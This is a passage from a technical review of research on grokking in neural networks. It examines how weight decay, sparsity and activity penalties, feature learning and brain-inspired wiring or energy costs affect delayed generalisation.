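Rounding errors are probably only part of the reason networks fail to generalise fully without weight decay. On a² + b², the network with the exact loss reached 85% without weight decay, but in another experiment by Barron and colleagues it reached 100% with λ = 0.2. The two experiments used different values of ε, so the comparison is imperfect. In Prieto and colleagues' tests, label smoothing, which trains a network towards slightly less than full confidence, prevented the rounding errors, but the network generalised only partly. They attribute this to a bias that label smoothing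 introduces.

Ungrokking, in which networks that had learned addition went back to memorising a small training set, is the hardest result to explain if weight decay only prevents rounding errors. According to Barron and colleagues, both Nanda and colleagues and Varma and colleagues computed the loss with 64-bit numbers, which preserve the training signal up to a margin of 36.7. With ε at its usual value, weight decay would have stopped the margin at around 18, so rounding should not have affected these experiments. The networks also already answered every training example correctly, so a penalty that only prevented rounding errors would not have made them switch to memorising.

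### Penalties on sparsity and rank

Tikeng Notsawo and colleagues produced grokking on addition modulo 97 with two penalties that favour different kinds of solution. Penalising absolute values favours sparse solutions, where most values are exactly zero. Penalising the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values, favours low-rank matrices, whose rows are all combinations of a few patterns.

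The choice of penalty can affect whether a model generalises. Suppose the true rule is y = x₁, and the only training example is x₁ = 2, x₂ = 1, y = 2. A model that computes a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ fits this example whenever 2a₁ + a₂ = 2. Weight decay favours the values (0.8, 0.4), which give wrong answers for most other inputs. A penalty on absolute values favours (1, 0), the true rule, because the absolute values sum to 1 instead of 1.2. A model that moved from the first solution to the second would learn to generalise while its Euclidean norm rose from 0.89 to 1.

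Tikeng Notsawo and colleagues studied the same problem with 30 measurements and 100 unknown values, five of them non-zero. With η = 0.1 and a penalty strength of 0.00001, the model soon fit the measurements and much later recovered the true values. With weight decay alone, it never recovered them. Weight decay could still cause a sudden change in test error long after the model had fit the data, but the model was only converging to a different wrong answer.

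They prove that a wide class of penalties leads to the same two phases as weak weight decay, fast fitting and then a slow drift. During the drift, each step moves the parameters by about ηλ times the slope of the penalty. Covering a given distance therefore takes a number of steps proportional to

1 / (ηλ)

The sum of absolute values has a slope of 1 for every positive parameter, however small, so the penalty subtracts the same amount, ηλ, at each step. With ηλ = 0.000001, a surplus value of 0.5 takes 500,000 steps to reach zero if nothing opposes it. Weight decay instead removes a fixed fraction of the value at each step, so it never brings the value to zero.

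The result on addition does not hold for every network. Prieto and colleagues point out that Nanda and colleagues' transformers never grokked with the penalty on absolute values. They suggest that this penalty can be too weak to stop the logits from growing. Scaling enlarges big parameters the most, while the penalty pulls on all parameters equally.

Ordinary weight decay can also favor sparsity. Suppose a network computes a weight w as the product of two parameters, u and v. Weight decay pushes u and v toward equal size, at which point (u² + v²)/2 equals |w|, so the decay acts as a penalty on |w|. This may partly explain why weight decay led to grokking in Tikeng Notsawo and colleagues' deeper models of the sparse problem but not in the shallow one. If the parameters started small, the deeper models could find the sparse solution even without a penalty.

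The comparison with brains might still hold in a broader form if any penalty, not just one on norm, can produce grokking. The theorem supports something like this. Once two solutions fit the training data equally well, even a weak additional pressure is enough to select one, though the weaker it is, the longer this takes.

But the broader idea explains much less. As with weight decay, the solution that minimises the penalty has to be the right one, and the theorem assumes this. Tikeng Notsawo and colleagues got the same pattern of delays with a penalty for any mismatch between the slopes of the network's output and those of the true function. That penalty contains information about the right answer and does not measure the use of a resource in any ordinary sense. A delay proportional to 1/(ηλ) therefore does not show that a network is economising. To apply the argument to an animal, one would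 still have to show that the general ability uses less energy than the specific responses it replaces.

### Grokking as slow feature learning

In 2023, Tanishq Kumar and colleagues proposed another account of grokking, which requires no penalty. They argued that grokking is a late move from what theorists call the lazy regime to the rich regime. In the lazy regime, a network's internal features barely change during training, and the network fits the data by recombining them. In the rich regime, the features themselves change to suit the task.

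Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) write in *Two Speeds of Learning* that, in the 2023 account by Kumar and colleagues, the delay depends on how well the initial features suit the task and on a factor that multiplies the network's output. If the factor is 100, a change of 0.01 in the unscaled output moves the final output by 1, so the network can fit its data while its features hardly change. Kumar and colleagues worked out the theory for a two-layer network learning polynomials by plain gradient descent.

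Later work narrowed the account's scope. Kumar and colleagues' example used squared error, which penalises an output for overshooting its target, so scaling up the outputs does not keep lowering the loss. Prieto and colleagues found no value of the output factor that produced grokking without regularisation when they used cross-entropy or more than one hidden layer. Changing the factor could lengthen or shorten the delay only in networks that would have generalised anyway. Rounding cannot explain why the deeper networks did not grok with squared error, because that loss involves no softmax.

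Chou and colleagues also dispute the timing. They measured how many dimensions a random projection of a network's features needs to keep the different answers separable at least half the time. Fewer dimensions mean better-organised features. In modular addition, permutations and sparse parity, this number fell well before test accuracy rose. Depending on the task and network, 20 to 80% of the total fall measured on training data came before grokking began, as did 5 to 50% of the fall measured on test data. At 5%, the older view that feature learning starts late is still nearly right. On the whole, though, feature learning seems to proceed slowly from the beginning, which agrees with Nanda and colleagues' observation that the trigonometric circuit grows long before it affects test accuracy.

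Gning and Dohmatob have a model in which slow feature learning can be calculated exactly. One input carries the right answer, +1 or −1, multiplied by a small number s. Another 360 inputs are random noise. With 400 examples, chance correlations between the noise and the answers let the model fit the training data quickly. The informative input acts through a product of two parameters, u and v, and its contribution c = s·u·v grows according to

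dc/dt = 2sq · c(1 − c)

when there is no weight decay. Here q is the share of the variation in the answers that the noise cannot fit, about 0.1 in this case. Making the signal ten times weaker makes learning ten times slower, and the model groks at λ = 0.

In this model, the rule is the high-norm solution. With s = 0.01, a full contribution of 1 needs u = v = 10, or a squared norm of 200. Weight decay lowers the final contribution to 1 − λ/(sq), which is 0.9 for λ = 0.0001 and zero for λ = 0.001. The second value removes the only informative feature, so the model never generalises. An animal could face a similar problem if the useful information in its surroundings were faint and detecting it took a lot of tissue.

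### Handwritten digits

Most of these experiments use artificial tasks, but Golechha (2024), in *Progress Measures for Grokking on Real-world Datasets*, used MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. Golechha trained a three-layer network on 1,000 images, starting with parameters eight times their usual size, and added a term to the loss to push the norm up. The network still generalised late, and its norm rose throughout. Golechha concludes that weight norms do not cause grokking.

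The write-up is inconsistent in places. Its formula adds the squared norm to the loss, which would push the norm down, so the sign is presumably a misprint. The loss is cross-entropy in the text but squared error in the list of settings. That list also includes weight decay of 0.01, although Truong and colleagues cite the result as grokking without weight decay.

The extra term had a strength of only 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, but Adam's constant ε can explain how it overcame weight decay. If the gradient of the training loss has almost vanished, Adam divides the extra term's gradient, 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ times the parameter, by roughly ε = 10⁻⁸. The result is 0.04 times the parameter, four times the pull of the weight decay. If that happened, training in effect rewarded a larger norm and the network still generalised. This counts against the idea Golechha was challenging, that a network must reach a low norm before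 it generalises. It is weaker evidence about efficiency, since Golechha did not measure how much norm each circuit needed.

Other experiments on the same images suggest the opposite. *On the Convergence Behavior of Preconditioned Gradient Descent* (2026) used cross-entropy, 200 images and parameters at 100 times their usual starting size, and found that the network generalised only by reducing its norm, though this is not necessary in every case. In a similar set-up, Prieto and colleagues found that the learning signal had rounded to zero for nearly all training examples early on. Weight decay brought the norm down, the signals returned, and test accuracy rose. So the norm had to fall, but quite possibly because rounding had removed most of the learning signal.

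Chou and colleagues doubt that the digits are a good example of grokking. In the version they studied, final test accuracy was only around 80%, and the features got worse before the late improvement. The delay requires greatly enlarged starting parameters and a small fraction of the 60,000 available images, and it disappeared when they went back to standard training. Their criticism applies to both sides, because the original evidence that norm controls grokking on natural images came from the same kind of set-up.

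### Adding up several pressures

Varma and colleagues suggest that grokking happens without weight decay because gradient descent has some built-in bias towards the generalising circuit. The speed of the switch would depend on the sum of this bias and the weight decay, so grokking would slow as weight decay falls but still happen at zero.

In networks without constant terms, once all training answers are right, gradient descent has a known tendency to increase the ratio of the margin to the norm raised to the power of the number of layers. Suppose a two-layer network goes from a margin of 10 at norm 5 to a margin of 30 at norm 8. The norm has risen by 60%, but the ratio has also risen, from 10/5² = 0.40 to 30/8² = 0.47. The network has become more efficient in much the same sense as in Varma and colleagues' theory. Prieto and colleagues argue that rounding errors stop this process early,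 which would explain why it seldom leads to grokking in practice.

Varma and colleagues offer the sum as speculation, but it makes a prediction about timing. If the built-in preference is worth as much as a weight decay of p, the delay should be roughly

delay ≈ C / (λ + p)

for some constant C. The delay multiplied by λ should then be smaller at weak weight decay. With p = 0.1, for instance, this product would be half of C at λ = 0.1 and 91% of C at λ = 1.

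Existing sweeps show little sign of this. In Xu's transformers, the number of steps times λ was larger at λ = 0.1 than at 0.5, the opposite of the prediction. Kim measured delays almost exactly proportional to 1/λ, which suggests that any pressure independent of λ is small. In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, the product rose from 22 at λ = 0.0001 to 25 at λ = 0.001 in the layered network under plain stochastic gradient descent. Taken at face value, those two figures imply that p is about 0.000015 and that the network should grok without any weight decay after about 1.7 million steps. This forecast rests on only two averages, but a longer run at λ = 0 could check it. That run should use the exact loss, so that rounding does not end it early.

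Ungrokking would be a better test of whether the built-in preference is for efficiency, because even a correct forecast would not show that. Researchers could take a network that has learned addition, switch off weight decay, keep the exact loss, and continue training on a few hundred sums. If gradient descent itself favours efficient circuits, the network should slowly go back to memorising. If it keeps the rule however long it trains, the preference either does not exist or is for something other than a low norm.

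## Networks trained with an explicit energy or wiring cost

Some training penalties represent the energy or wiring a brain uses, which weight decay was not designed to do. Experiments with these penalties separately test whether economy helps a network generalize. They penalize a connection's existence, length, use or change, whereas weight decay penalizes the size of the parameters by λ‖θ‖², up to a constant.

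### Connection costs in simulated evolution

In *The evolutionary origins of modularity* (2013), Clune, Mouret and Lipson evolved small networks that received eight pixels, four on the left and four on the right. Certain patterns on each side counted as objects, and the task was to detect whether both sides contained one. Each run had a population of 1,000 networks and lasted 25,000 generations. Fitter networks left more copies, and random mutations added, removed or altered connections.

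In 50 runs, selection considered only the share of correct answers. In 50 others it also considered

connection cost = Σ (length of connection)²

Doubling a connection's length quadruples this cost, but doubling its strength leaves the cost unchanged. Weight decay, by contrast, depends on strength and ignores length. The cost has no coefficient λ that converts it into units of performance. Only performance counted in about three out of four comparisons. In the rest, a network won outright only if it was at least as good on both performance and cost and better on one of them, so a lower cost alone never let it beat a more accurate network outright.

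| | Performance only | Performance and connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Median share of correct answers | 98% | 100% |
| Median modularity | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Runs with left and right inputs in separate modules | 0% | 56% |
| Generations to adapt from "both sides" to "either side" | 65 | 3 |
| Generations to adapt from "either side" to "both sides" | 222.5 | 12 |

Modularity here measures how many more connections fall inside clusters than chance would produce. Penalizing the number of connections instead of their length gave similar results, but using a random number as the second objective did not. Clune and colleagues suggest that penalizing connections improved accuracy because networks with fewer connections have fewer values to get right.

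The experiment does not test generalisation in the sense used for grokking, since every network saw all 256 possible patterns. It measures how quickly networks adapt to a new task, which depends on how that task relates to the old one. Both tasks require the network to recognise an object on each side and differ only in how they combine the two answers. A new task with no parts in common with the old one might not favour the modular networks. The connection cost also still applied after the switch, so the experiment can't separate its continued effect from the benefit of starting with a modular network.

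Modularity alone does not show that a network is a better solution. Clune and colleagues found that networks with low wiring cost tend to be modular even when they are random and do nothing useful. *The Evolutionary Origins of Hierarchy* reports a similar link between low wiring cost and hierarchy in random networks. Networks that solve the pixel task perfectly exist at many combinations of wiring cost and modularity, but only those with the lowest cost are reliably modular. Selection for low wiring cost therefore favored some networks over others that performed equally well, as weight decay is supposed to do in grokking. The modularity it favored was useful because the task itself had two halves.

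Networks without idle neurons can be slower to adapt to a new task. When Sager and colleagues took networks trained on addition and retrained them on subtraction, those that still had their idle neurons learned faster than those without them.

### Wiring costs in recurrent networks

In a recurrent network, neurons feed signals back to one another, which lets the network hold information over time. Jascha Achterberg and colleagues introduced a version in 2023 in which every neuron has a position in space. Sheeran, Ham and colleagues (2024), in *Spatial embedding promotes a specific form of modularity*, give its penalty as

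γ · Σ |w| · D · C

with the sum running over all connections. The constant γ plays the role of λ, w is the connection's strength and D is the distance it spans. C, the communicability, counts all the routes between the two neurons, direct and indirect, so a connection between neurons that already have many links costs more. Sheeran and colleagues arranged 100 neurons in a 5 × 5 × 4 grid. If C is the same, a connection between opposite corners costs 6.4 times as much as one of equal strength between neighbours.

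The networks had to remember a goal's location and later choose whichever of two options was closer to it. According to Sheeran and colleagues, the 2023 work found several features of real brains in such networks: modules, neurons that respond to mixtures of information, and activity with a spatial pattern. In their own comparison, networks with a plain penalty on |w| also became modular, but less so, and the strong connections in those networks were not especially short.

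Some of this follows from the penalty, since penalising length favours short connections whatever the task. Learning the task also seems to counteract that preference, as the correlation between a connection's strength and its length went from −0.43 halfway through training to −0.28 at the end. *Geometric constraints and cognitive inputs jointly shape emergent brain dynamics and topology* describes the same sequence in a related model, in which spatial structure formed first and was then partly lost as the network learned the task.

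These results do not show that a wiring cost improves generalisation. Sheeran and colleagues present only networks that reached at least 90% accuracy on the goal task and 45% on a second task, recognising spoken digits, so accuracy is a poor way to compare the penalties. They do show that the cost changes how a network arranges a solution. *Growing Brains* (2023) likewise found that a wiring cost produced modules that were distinct in both position and function. *Harnessing cortical geometry, wiring, and function as inductive biases* (2026) replaces the artificial grid with data from real cortex, which makes the distances more realistic but leaves open how general the findings are.

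### A network that saves energy by predicting

Ali, Ahmad and colleagues (2022), in *Predictive coding is a consequence of energy efficiency in recurrent neural networks*, charged for activity and for nothing else. Their network had 784 neurons, each driven by one pixel of a handwritten digit. The digits appeared in numerical order, with 0 after 9. A neuron's total input, a, was the brightness of its pixel plus the signals from other neurons, and training minimised the average

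(1/NT) · Σ |a|

over N neurons and T time steps. Weight decay charges for a connection even if no signal ever passes through it, whereas this cost depends on the signals that arrive.

The network could not change the brightness of the pixels, so it could lower the cost only by sending inhibition that cancelled them at the right moment. For example, if a pixel has a brightness of 0.8 and the other neurons contribute −0.7, the total is 0.1. Because the neurons' contributions come from the previous time step, the network has to predict the next image.

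After training, the inhibition resembled the next digit and became more precise as a sequence went on. Around 17 neurons specialised in prediction. When Ali and colleagues switched these off, the network no longer improved during a sequence, while switching off the same number of other neurons had little effect.

That the network learned to predict is less surprising than that it specialised. Since a is the pixel minus whatever the inhibition cancels, minimising |a| amounts to minimising prediction error, as Ali and colleagues acknowledge. The network handled new handwriting, but the digits always came in the same order. It had to learn only ten transitions and could have stored them as a list, so the experiment can't show whether an energy cost favours rules over stored answers.

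Ali and colleagues also trained networks on a different objective, which combined the neurons' outputs with a penalty on squared weights. They chose λ so that these networks used about as much energy as the first ones, but the new networks relied on broad inhibition instead of targeted predictions. Two networks can therefore use similar amounts of energy but differ in how much they have learned about their input.

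There is a real link between activity and parameter norm, however. Suppose every signal reaching a neuron carries independent noise with variance σ². The noise then adds

σ²‖w‖²

to the neuron's average squared input, where w is the list of its incoming weights. This is a norm penalty whose strength depends on the noise. Ali and colleagues derive a similar effect for their own cost. If neurons are noisy, a charge for activity could therefore act partly like weight decay even though energy use does not depend on the weights directly.

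In a later experiment, a network learned something closer to a general method. Nortmann, Sulewski and Kietzmann (2025), in *Predictive remapping and allocentric coding as consequences of energy efficiency*, gave a network a series of glimpses of a picture, along with signals about the eye movements between them. Trained only to reduce the same energy cost, it learned to predict what the eye would land on by converting positions relative to the eye into positions within the picture, a conversion that can be used for many different eye movements. Here too, though, accurate prediction directly lowered the energy cost. Zhang, Chitic and Bohté (2025), in *Energy optimization induces predictive-coding properties in a multi-compartment spiking neural network model*, extend the idea to neurons that communicate in spikes.

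### The energy cost of changing connections

Li and van Rossum (2020), in *Energy efficient synaptic plasticity*, charge for change. Their cost is

M = Σ |w(t) − w(t−1)|

over all connections and all training steps. This is the first of the two formulas that Jiang and colleagues later used for simulated flies. A weight that stays the same costs nothing, however large it is. Li and van Rossum also do not add M to the loss. They train networks in the usual way and calculate how much energy the changes would have taken.

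Most of those changes cancel out. A weight that rises by 1, falls by 1 and rises by 1 again has used three units of energy to end up one unit from where it started. The least possible energy is the sum of the distances between the initial and final weights. For a single artificial neuron with N inputs that learns P random patterns with random answers, Li and van Rossum estimate that

actual energy / minimum energy = √(πP) / (2 − P/N)

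With 1,000 inputs, the ratio is 56 for 1,000 patterns and about 770 for 1,900 patterns. The paper gives about 900 for 1,900 patterns because the simulated weights wander less far than the formula assumes. At 2,000 patterns the neuron reaches its capacity, and the formula gives infinity.

The energy also rises steeply with the number of patterns. Learning 1,000 patterns takes about 2,000 updates and learning 1,900 takes about 380,000, so fewer than twice as many patterns need 190 times the energy. Because the answers are random, the network can only memorise them, and the energy this takes grows with the number of answers stored, much as the norm of a memorising circuit does. But the network uses energy only to learn the answers, not to keep them.

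Li and van Rossum's remedy, synaptic caching, splits each weight into a temporary part and a permanent part. Changes accumulate in the temporary part, which takes little energy to change but fades. Once the temporary part passes a threshold, the synapse adds it to the permanent part, which takes more energy to change. A higher threshold means fewer permanent changes but more upkeep and more forgetting. In the best case, where temporary changes neither fade nor need upkeep, total energy falls to the minimum.

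In that best case, the two parts always add up to the weight that ordinary training would have produced. The network therefore learns exactly the same function and generalizes no better, even though training uses several hundred times less energy. Ordinary training on handwritten digits used at least 20 times the minimum energy, and caching could save anywhere from almost none to nearly all of the excess, depending on how fast temporary changes faded and how much energy it took to maintain them. *Competitive plasticity to reduce the energetic costs of learning* combines caching with limits on which synapses may change.

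If training did minimise the cost of changing weights, it might even prevent grokking. In the three-number example, moving from the memorised solution (3, 0, 0) to the rule (1, 1, 1) changes the weights by 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 units. Both solutions fit the training data, so the network could avoid that change by keeping the memorised one. A plasticity cost would favour whichever solution the network found first, whereas weight decay moves the network towards the rule.

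### Biological costs on grokking tasks

No work from 2025 or 2026 appears to have applied a wiring-length or plasticity penalty to a grokking task. *Deep Neural Networks Training Efficiency* (2026) measures energy use during training on addition modulo 113 but does not penalize it.

The nearest experiment is older. Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, trained a layered network on 80% of the sums modulo 59 with the penalty

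λ · Σ d|w|

where d is the length of a connection. They also swapped neurons within a layer whenever this shortened the wiring, which lowers the cost without changing what the network computes. The network formed three visible modules, and removing any one of them cut its accuracy from 100% to between 15% and 34%. But accuracy was 100% without the wiring cost as well, so the task left no room for improvement, and they did not study the delay before generalisation. When the networks learned simple formulas instead, the cost increased their error, in one case about tenfold. The wiring cost made the networks simpler to read, with no sign that it made them more general.

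An activity cost, on the other hand, has produced grokking. Tiwari, Chauhan and Singh (2026), in *Radial Suppression Accelerates Algorithmic Generalization*, trained layered networks on half of the pairs in arithmetic modulo 97:

| Penalty | Average epochs to grok | Final test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Weak weight decay (0.001) | Did not grok | 1.7% |
| Strong weight decay (0.1) | 15,540 | 100% |
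| Average squared activity | 15,000 | 100% |
| Distance of activity from a target | 2,460 | 100% |

The activity penalty worked about as well as strong weight decay, perhaps because the two are nearly the same in this task. If each of the two numbers switches on one of 97 inputs, every weight in the first layer affects one example in 97. If a neuron's weights also average about zero, its mean squared input is roughly the sum of its squared weights divided by 97. Penalizing activity in that layer is therefore nearly equivalent to weight decay, though the two differ in later layers.

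The fastest penalty was not an energy cost. For a layer of d neurons with activity h, it is

(1/d) · (‖h‖ − √d)²

which rises when activity is too low as well as when it is too high. With 512 neurons the target is about 22.6, so a layer that cut its activity to 10 would save energy and incur a larger penalty. Tiwari and colleagues attribute the speed-up to stopping activity from growing, which is close to Prieto and colleagues' explanation based on growing logits.

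Leon (2026), in *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons*, added seven mechanisms modelled on the brain to networks learning sparse parity and a second task with some deliberately wrong labels. Regulating activity again helped most, here through homeostasis, which controls how much the network uses each neuron. Thinning out the connections, the mechanism closest to a wiring cost, came second.
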